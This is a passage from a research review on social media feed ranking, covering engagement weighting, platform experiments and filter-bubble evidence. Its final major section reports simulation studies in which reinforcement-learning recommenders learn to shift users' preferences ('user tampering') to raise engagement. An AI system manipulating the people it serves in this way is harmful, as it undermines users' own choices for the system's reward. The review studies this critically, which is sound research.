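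They then ranked each person's posts, about twenty, by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. However, nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and the attacks on the reader's side that they contained. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make feeds both more pleasant and more one-sided. Another version broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, which reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. There may also have been few civil posts from opponents to promote, since each person had only about twenty posts and half of those were picked for engagement.

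The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one point in time. Twitter, now X, has since rebuilt much of its ranking system.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) audited the X feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to label the values that each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and societal security. They then measured which values the ranking tended to promote among posts from followed accounts. Participants' own values correlated positively with the values in those accounts' posts (0.30) but negatively with the values that the ranking promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication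 the Republican figure was slightly positive.

This is weaker evidence about preferences than Milli and colleagues' direct question, because someone who cares about nature may not want to read about it on X. The most useful result is that the posts participants liked and reposted tended to match their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), while the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People probably often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the ranking gives them far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and X then shows them more of those posts. They had labelled engagement data for only 149 people, however, and say the idea needs a causal test. If they are right, X's later cut in the reply weight should have narrowed the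 gap.

These results may not apply to TikTok, where watch time matters a lot in ranking. Users can watch a video to the end without deciding to respond to it, so TikTok's feed could differ from what they want for other reasons.

### Facebook's 2018 reweighting

Facebook had already tried to favour kinds of engagement it considered better, including comments. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reconstructs the episode from internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would promote "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family. He cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

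Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook staff worked out the weights in little more than a month. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without comment was worth 5, a reply to an event invitation was worth 15 (Hagey and Horwitz give 30), and a substantial comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

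Facebook based these numbers partly on stated preferences, surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments to predict which responses would lead people to post more. But a comment could earn 30 points whether it was kind or furious, and Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out that the document describing this work mentions no questions about what the posts or comments contained.

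Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook later that year that divisive posts were doing best. He cited a list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. A political party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Publishers and parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but Facebook's own data scientists reached similar conclusions. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts, and according to one memo, posts with more negative comments got more clicks. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

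Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook gave an "angry" emoji reaction the weight of five likes. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it to show that they disliked something, but Facebook's system would then show them more of the same. The company cut the weight to four likes in 2018, then to one and a half, and to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not fall.

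Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that "love" reactions had received the same boost as "angry" ones and were far more common, at 11 billion a week compared with 429 million. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook's feed was driven mainly by anger. It matters less for the posts that worried Facebook's staff, because the system scores each post separately and angry reactions were concentrated on misinformation and low-quality news.

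Engagement did not fall when Facebook removed the weight on angry reactions. The company was more reluctant to make changes that it expected to reduce engagement. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how likely they were to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests showed that stopping reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but not to launch it if it noticeably reduced the company's measure of meaningful interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

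### Whether retention is a better target

Companies can fairly reply to much of this that they do not rely on clicks alone. Thompson (2017) wrote in *Fortune* that Facebook thought of each user as having two identities, only one of which was the "behavioral self" of clicks and likes. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies now predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use the prediction in ranking. They also agreed that this can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back, which supports the argument that lasting profits depend on satisfied users. In a training video for the 2018 change, a Facebook employee similarly said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

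Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this reply some support. People differ in what else they could be doing, so as a feed gets worse, those with the best alternatives leave first. If visits get longer while fewer people visit, a company has good reason to suspect that its feed is hard to put down. But users stay as long as they benefit at all, so retention is little guide to how much they benefit. The model also assumes that users foresee how long they will scroll, but Allcott and colleagues' participants consistently underestimated it.

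Habit makes the problem worse. In the experiment, about a fifth of the reduction in use remained six weeks after the payments ended. If habits form in the same way as they fade, a change that kept people scrolling for an extra 56 minutes a day for three weeks would still add about 12 minutes a day six weeks after the company reversed it. Retention figures might therefore improve even if the change did not benefit users. A longer test would not remove this effect, because the habit would continue for as long as the change did. People may also keep returning because their friends have not left, as in the collective trap.

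Facebook's experience in 2018 fits this account. Tests that August found that the new ranking had mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, but in surveys that summer many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook did notice in April that the change was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September it had shifted the balance back towards video in eleven countries. Retention seems to be a useful measure of whether people dislike a feed enough to leave, but a poor guide to whether they use it from habit and would prefer to use it less.

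Survey answers are better evidence of what users want than clicks are, but they are much scarcer and usually concern one post at a time. A user can want every post they see and still regret spending the evening on the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing the answer with how much they do spend. With the hard-to-put-down feed from the table, a user would want to see 5 items but would see 10. They warn against simply minimising this gap, since it is zero for anyone who has quit.

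A company could also track how many users set limits on their own use. If that number rose after a ranking change, it would suggest that the change works against what users want. This only works if people know the limits exist. Allcott and colleagues note that most large platforms and phones already offer time limits but keep them deep in settings menus, where few people use them.

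## Whether ranking causes exposure or reflects demand

The third premise of the argument is that ranking changes what people see. The objection is that people would seek out much the same posts anyway. Both can be partly true, and Twitter acknowledged in a 2021 post about its own research that what a person sees depends on both how they use the system and how it is designed. To separate these influences, researchers have to estimate what the same person would have seen under a different ranking rule.

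### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is the extra exposure an item receives under one ranking rule compared with a named alternative, though people often use the word without naming the alternative. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) list three common meanings: more reach than under some baseline algorithm, distribution of any kind, and exposure that users did not choose. They consider the term too ambiguous to use in law.

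The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* uses the first meaning and refers to a "neutral baseline", but no way of ordering posts is neutral. For example, a post might reach 100 people under a platform's ranking, 50 under a reverse-chronological feed and 200 under a feed ordered by total likes. The platform's ranking would then have doubled the post's audience compared with the reverse-chronological feed, but halved it compared with the feed ordered by likes.

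Most researchers compare ranked feeds with the reverse-chronological feed, because it is simple and some platforms still offer it, but it has its own biases. It favours accounts that post often or that posted just before the user opened the app, and it leaves out everyone the user doesn't follow. It may also reflect the ranking it is meant to exclude, because users may have found some of the accounts they follow through the platform's recommendations.

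### YouTube and the rabbit hole

In the late 2010s, critics argued that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, which they called a rabbit hole. Researchers tested this with automated accounts that clicked on whatever YouTube suggested. According to *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, these audits found that blindly following recommendations led to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But studies of real users' records suggested that people mostly reached extreme content in other ways, such as through links on other websites. Subscribers can also find a channel's next video without a recommendation.

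Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulation to explain how both findings could be right. A test account accepts suggestions that most people would ignore. In an invented example, 5% of suggested videos are extreme. An account that picks suggestions at random has a 64% chance of watching at least one extreme video in 20 steps. A viewer who is a fiftieth as likely to pick an extreme suggestion as any other suggestion has about a 2% chance.

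Test accounts can show what a system offers in response to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. Records of real users show what people watched and how they reached it, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. A viewer who arrives through a subscription may have discovered the channel through a recommendation, and a viewer who clicks on a recommended video might have searched for it anyway.

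Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods to address this gap in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Researchers run such bots in pairs, with one behaving like a real user and the other following recommendations. Comparing what the two watch helps separate the system's influence from the user's taste.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, conclude from earlier research that there is little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, call the evidence on all three ideas mixed and say that almost every paper defines them differently. The claim that YouTube routinely turns ordinary viewers into extremists now looks weak. A narrower claim, that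 recommendations sometimes introduce a receptive minority to extreme channels, is harder to rule out, because a study of average viewers could easily miss this effect. YouTube has also changed its system over the years, so an early audit and a later study may disagree and both be correct about the version they examined.

When a platform offers two feeds, a simpler approach is to compare them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same real Twitter users at the same time, after Elon Musk bought the company but before it became X. Right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in the algorithmic feeds. Like Milli and colleagues' audit, this design holds the user's tastes and followed accounts constant, so it provides good evidence that ranking changes exposure. An experiment is needed to find out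 whether the exposure then changes the user.

### The 2020 election experiments

The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with researchers at Meta, which had agreed not to block any results. The participants were adults who had consented, and the changes to their feeds lasted about three months. The table combines figures from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton SPIA, 2023) and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). Affective polarisation means dislike of the opposing party relative to one's own.

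| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what Facebook users saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Political content up 15%, untrustworthy sources up 69%, uncivil posts down 43% | No significant change in affective polarisation or other key attitudes |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy sources down 31% | No significant change in polarisation, but lower news knowledge |
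| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share down from 54% to 36% | No measurable change on eight measures |

These results strongly support the premise that ranking changes exposure, but not always in the direction critics expect. Facebook's ranking showed people a smaller share of political and untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, but a larger share of uncivil posts. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, finds the reduction in political content unsurprising, because most people prefer almost anything to political media and platforms would happily avoid the trouble it brings. Removing reshares led people to learn less news, because more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

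The answer also depends on whether one measures exposure as a share of the feed or in total. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the algorithmic feed. Their daily use was 37% above that of the average US user, compared with 73% above for the algorithmic group. If people saw as many posts per minute in both feeds, the chronological group saw about 9% less political content in total, even though politics took up more of their feed, and about a third more content from untrustworthy sources.

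The experiment on like-minded sources also shows that users' own tastes affect what they engage with. People who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources were more likely to react to, comment on or share the ones they did see. They saw more posts from the other side but were slightly less likely to engage with each one.

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects on attitudes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. One likely reason for the small effects is that political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw. A participant in the comparison group saw 267 posts on a typical day, so if politics made up the same share of participants' feeds, the change removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Participants also got news from television, friends and other websites, and attitudes are hard to shift in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

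The researchers reduced exposure to like-minded sources because they thought increasing it would be unethical. They warn that an increase might not have an equal and opposite effect. The participants had also been using Facebook before the study, so any lasting influence it had already had on them would be present in both groups.

### Two experiments on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed a much narrower set of posts. The researchers built a browser extension that reordered the "For You" feed on X as it loaded, so they didn't need the company's help. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers targeted posts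 with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American adults completed the study. After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants spent a week with the targeted posts moved far down the feed, while others had extra ones inserted. Each group had its own comparison group. Participants then rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees.

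Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Each interval only just excludes zero, but the evidence is stronger because two separate groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. That comparison makes the shifts sound larger than two degrees does, and the study did not establish how long they lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by 5.1 and 3.7 points out of 100, but these differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

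The experiment shows that a ranking system could affect how people feel about their political opponents. But the researchers chose the posts by their content, so it doesn't show that ranking by engagement has this effect. They suspect that X already amplifies hostile posts, since political posts get more engagement than other kinds. However, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. On this evidence, an engagement-based feed might increase hostility mainly by showing more political posts, both hostile and moderate.

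In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking by randomly assigning American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. They paid participants to keep to that feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had not, the researchers could measure the effects of starting and stopping the algorithm separately.

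| Outcome | Chronological users given the algorithm | Algorithmic users given the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |
| Well-being | No significant change | No significant change |

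Among people who started using the algorithm, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher than among those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 points lower. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and stopping use of the algorithm did not reverse them.

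To explain the difference, Gauthier and colleagues compared the contents of the two feeds. News organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. For political activists, the shares were 22% and 27%. People who started using the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would not have removed these posts, because the users had chosen to follow the accounts.

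This finding makes it harder to treat ranking and demand as separate explanations, because users choose to follow an account but might never have done so without the ranking. It also supports the worry that earlier recommendations continue to influence a chronological feed, which may be one reason the 2020 experiments found so little. That explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who kept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not adjust for something like a desire for control. The mechanism also can't explain the results for polarisation, which did not change in either direction.

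### Isolating the reward for engagement

Neither experiment on X isolates the effect of ranking by engagement, because X's algorithm also differs from a chronological feed in other ways, such as showing posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, came closer by building a small news site whose ranking they controlled. Each participant saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. Each response changed the order of the list for later participants.

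The ranking added points to an article as follows:

points for the reader's own political group = 1 + ηh

points for each other group = (1 − λ)(1 + ηh)

Here h is 1 if the reader liked or shared the article and 0 otherwise, η is the reward for doing so, and λ is the degree of personalisation. When η and λ are both zero, everyone sees the same list, ordered by clicks. When λ is 1, readers on the left, in the centre and on the right each get a list based only on their own group's behaviour.

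In a first experiment, 432 people preferred articles that matched their politics and were about 9% more likely to click on an article for each place higher it appeared. At that rate, the top article in a list of ten would get about twice as many clicks as an equally appealing one at the bottom. Readers with strong views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for other readers. If η is 100, a click from a reader who likes or shares half the time is worth 51 points on average, while a click from one who does so 35% of the time is worth 36. The reward therefore gives people with strong views more influence over what everyone in their group sees.

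The main experiment, with 1,534 participants, compared the neutral ranking with one that had full personalisation and a reward of 100. Under the personalised ranking, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist news. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

Because both settings changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the researchers' simulations, each setting increased extreme clicking, but personalisation had the larger effect. A platform that stopped rewarding likes and shares but kept personalised feeds might therefore solve less than half the problem. The participants also had to click on an article about a contentious topic, whereas Facebook users can scroll past such articles. Finally, the study measured clicks, and the 2020 experiments show that clicks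 can change a good deal without any measurable change in attitudes.

### What experiments on individuals miss

Like a company's A/B tests, the field experiments described here changed feeds for only a small fraction of a platform's users, so they did not change creators' incentives. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 study of chronological feeds, and Munger considers the effect on producers the study's most important omission. Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in how people think it is normal to argue, and effects that pass from one person to another, as when a participant with a calmer feed still talks to friends whose feeds contain as much anger as before.

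Suppose a ranking change shifts a person's attitude by *a* through their own feed, and by a further *b* if everyone else's feed changes too. An experiment on a few users measures only *a*, but changing the whole platform has an effect of *a* + *b*. If *a* is 0.02 SD, the full effect is 0.12 SD when *b* is 0.10 SD (six times the experimental result), 0.02 SD when *b* is zero, and zero when *b* is −0.02 SD. The experimental result is the same in all three cases, so a small result can't be evidence that *b* is large.

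There are reasons to expect b to matter. The Polish party's shift to negative posts after Facebook's 2018 reweighting, if the party described it accurately, was an effect of this kind. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) reduced polarisation by only 0.03 SD with a set of alternative rankings, but they expect a larger effect if platforms adopted them, partly because creators would respond. Creators can also respond unhelpfully. If every feed became chronological, they would have a reason to post constantly to stay near the top. Measuring b would require changing the ranking for whole communities or countries and leaving it unchanged in similar ones, which only a platform or a regulator could arrange.

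### From politics to adolescents

Studies of adults' political attitudes are a poor guide to effects on adolescents' mental health. Party loyalty is among the most stable things researchers measure in adults, so a feed that fails to change it in three months might still affect a 14-year-old's sleep or feelings about their body. The amount of relevant content may also differ greatly. Politics was a small part of most Facebook feeds, but a teenager who lingers on dieting videos could see them many times an hour. Gauthier and colleagues' finding on well-being is the most relevant, but their participants were about 50 on average and used X, so it is weak evidence that Instagram or TikTok is safe for teenagers.

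The political effects are also hard to generalise to mental health. A two-degree change in warmth towards a party is not evidence about the risk of depression. Piccardi and colleagues' participants felt angrier while reading hostile posts but did not report significantly more anger afterwards.

The findings about exposure are more likely to carry over, because they concern how feeds work rather than what they contain. A change in ranking can greatly alter what a person sees, and the accounts they follow as a result can keep shaping their feed after the ranking changes back. The 2020 experiments are also a reason to be cautious about audits that use test accounts registered as teenagers. Such an audit can show that a platform offers harmful videos to a child who behaves in a certain way, but showing that the videos made real children ill requires evidence about their health.

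## Whether ranking systems learn to change their users

A feed can change its users by accident, as when X's algorithm led people to activists whom they then chose to follow. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). He argues that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks will "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He thinks that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so making users more extreme would help the algorithm maximise clicks.

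Making a user more predictable helps a platform only if it lets the system find more items that the user will click on, since a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable. The argument that ranking systems learn to change their users therefore depends on four premises. Training has to reward engagement over a long period, beyond the next response. The system's choices have to alter what people want. The altered users have to engage more than they otherwise would. And training has to find this strategy among all the other ways of raising engagement.

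### Short and long horizons

X's score has no term for what the user will do tomorrow. Reinforcement learning (RL) can take later responses into account. It trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of showing each item in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of steps:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

rₜ is the reward at step t, such as a click, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

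Suppose that a user sees one video today and one tomorrow. A cookery video has a 50% chance of a click and leaves the user's tastes alone. A political video has only a 30% chance today, but seeing it raises the chance of a click on a similar video tomorrow to 80%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Video shown today | Expected clicks today | Most expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
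| Political | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A system that predicts only the next response shows the cookery video, because 0.5 clicks today exceeds 0.3. A system trained on the two-day total accepts 0.2 fewer clicks today for 0.3 more tomorrow, provided that γ is above two-thirds. Only the second system's training directly rewards accepting less engagement now for a more engaged user later.

The short-horizon system can still change the user. If the political video had a 55% chance of a click today, both systems would show it, and the user's tastes would shift in the same way. The long-horizon system's choice is also not always bad for the user. The arithmetic would be the same if the second video were a beginner's chess lesson that few people click on but that starts some of them on a lasting hobby.

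### Simulated users

Researchers have examined the argument with formal models and computer simulations. None of the three studies described here involved real users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) simulated people whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. People with certain preferences also chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The researchers trained one recommender for immediate engagement and used reinforcement learning to train another for engagement over the whole interaction. They then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

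| Training | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training produced 31% more engagement than short-run training, but with items that users would originally have valued at roughly nothing. Short-run training pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised RL system. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but few companies would consider it so.

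A real company cannot observe preferences directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it gave the unpenalised RL system a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A company relying on such a check would therefore underestimate the problem.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful in publicising the work, saying the study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

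Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" without assuming that the system tries to change its users. They compare the actual policy with the one that the same training process would produce if recommendations had no effect on what users want. If the two policies would ever make different recommendations, the actual policy exploits user tampering. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* asks the same question about Russell's example, and guesses that training would favour extreme content even if recommendations didn't change users, because it also gets clicks in the short term. If so, the content might still do harm, but Russell's explanation of why the system recommends it would be wrong.

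In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, a recommender suggests 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises partisan users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies of polarisation.

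The trained policy worked in three phases. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's politics, and the second quarter to show mainly articles from the side the user disliked. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which now got more clicks. This strategy can increase total clicks. For example, if eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the strong-left user to the limit, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing 30 left-wing articles to an unchanged user would get 12. The policy did not use this strategy on centrists because it could not change them in the simulation.

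A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then kept to the best-performing source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The similar rewards also weaken the prediction that systems on real platforms will learn to tamper. If tampering adds little even in a simulation designed to permit it, the noise in real behaviour could easily hide the gain. The blog post about Russell's claim similarly objects that showing people what they already like probably brings far larger gains than changing what they like.

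### Selection without planning

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that a short-horizon learner can learn long-horizon behaviour. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the training process can pick it up. Training only on immediate reward is supposed to keep the incentive to change users hidden.

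The researchers tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers a learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round should therefore defect, and with ordinary training the learners almost always did. They then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often came to cooperate, although each learner was still trained on immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation when they were compared, so they were more likely to be copied.

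Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article always increases interest in its topic, and users who dislike their recommendations use the service less. With the copying procedure, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted further, and the mix of users changed faster. A platform's audience can become more predictable when the users it predicts badly leave, even if nobody's interests change. They stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so the result concerns only how selection speeds it up. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

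A company's A/B tests are a similar kind of selection. Suppose engineers compare two short-horizon rankings from the two-day example, one of which happens to favour the political video. In a one-day test, that ranking gets 0.3 clicks against the other's 0.5, so the engineers reject it. In a two-day test, it gets 1.1 against 1.0, so they adopt it, though they did not intend to change anyone and the model did not optimise for doing so. The year-long holdout experiments that Moehring and colleagues recommend would reveal more about users' welfare, but a company that judged them by engagement alone would select more strongly for rankings that change people profitably.

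Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects. A platform could do something similar by reassigning users between versions every day. Rotation worked well in the game but failed in the news recommender. It would also prevent a company from measuring slow effects that it should know about.

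### What companies have deployed

The simplest objection to Russell's account is that many deployed rankers mainly make short-horizon predictions. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning (RL) recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. *RecoMind* (2025), a proposal for making RL easier to adopt, calls moving existing industrial systems to RL costly and risky. There are important exceptions, however.

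YouTube put a reinforcement-learning recommender into production by 2018. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* that it added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to cover an evening's viewing but too short to cover a change in political outlook. It was one of many sources of candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the results. One improvement to the recommender raised viewing time by 0.85%, but both versions in that test had the same reward, so the gain is not evidence about the effect of adding up rewards over a longer period.

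The way the policy was trained would have made it hard to learn a strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, where the articles that polarise users are mostly ones they don't click on. The policy learned only from recommendations that earned some reward, and a video that the user ignored earned none.

The system also learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues weighted each record by the new policy's probability of showing the video divided by the old recommenders' probability. A full correction would also multiply by the corresponding ratio for every later video, but they left those ratios out because they make the estimates very unstable. The system therefore credited a video with what users went on to do under the old recommendations. In the two-day example, if the old system always followed the political video with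 a cookery one, the new system would credit the political video with 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 clicks and would not discover the better sequence. Later work is reducing this problem, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) sets out a correction that covers several steps.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes an RL system that Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company, has fully launched. The system is rewarded when users return to the app quickly, across many sessions. This meets the long-horizon premise, since at least one deployed recommender optimises for more than the next click.

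Kuaishou's newer OneRec also uses RL, but its reward concerns one video at a time, the same short horizon as X's. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model generates 512 videos for a user, a second model scores the user's likely response to each, and training makes the above-average ones more probable. OneRec also learns to imitate past viewing sessions after discarding the half with the shortest play time, though, which could favour videos that lead to long sessions even if they score poorly themselves. At the time of the report, OneRec handled about a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's two main apps. Its successor can learn from users' actual responses instead of predicted ones, and the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) finds that this tends to favour time spent in the app over likes and other interactions.

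Conversely, a system can have a long horizon without RL. A simple predictor trained to estimate clicks over both days of the example would predict 1.1 clicks for the political video and show it. Pinterest now uses a version of this idea in several parts of its service. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes signals that predict deeper engagement later in a session and whether users take up activities beyond their established interests. A regulator would therefore learn more from the period over which a company counts rewards than from whether it uses RL.

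### Whether it is happening

No public study shows a deployed recommender giving up engagement to change its users. Such a study would be difficult because people's preferences also change with age, news and friends, and a lasting change in behaviour may not be a change in preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily showed some users more of one kind of content. Their engagement with that content could stay higher afterwards because the system had detected an existing taste that it had rarely tested before, which from outside looks much like creating a new one.

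The evidence for the other premises depends on what the system is supposed to change, and for political opinions it is weak. The 2020 election experiments found no measurable effect on attitudes, and the shift in views on X appeared without any measured loss of engagement. D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the idea that committed users are worth more, since readers with strong views liked or shared more of what they clicked on. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) shows in a mathematical model that users can limit the drift in their opinions by deliberately ignoring some recommendations, though they have to notice the drift first.

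The argument is much stronger for habits. Allcott and colleagues found that using social media now increases use weeks later, and habitual users return more often, which is what a retention reward measures. A system like Kuaishou's would therefore be rewarded for showing videos that build a habit, even if they produced somewhat less immediate engagement. It is not known whether the system has found such videos.

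A company could test whether its long-horizon ranking system changes users by identifying items that the system promotes despite low predicted immediate engagement, and withholding them from one randomly chosen group of users but not from another. After some weeks, it would give both groups the same feed from a model that had not learned from their recent behaviour. Any remaining difference in what they watched, or in how much time they said they wanted to spend, would come from a change in the users rather than from what the system had learned about them.

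## Whether social media use harms adolescent mental health

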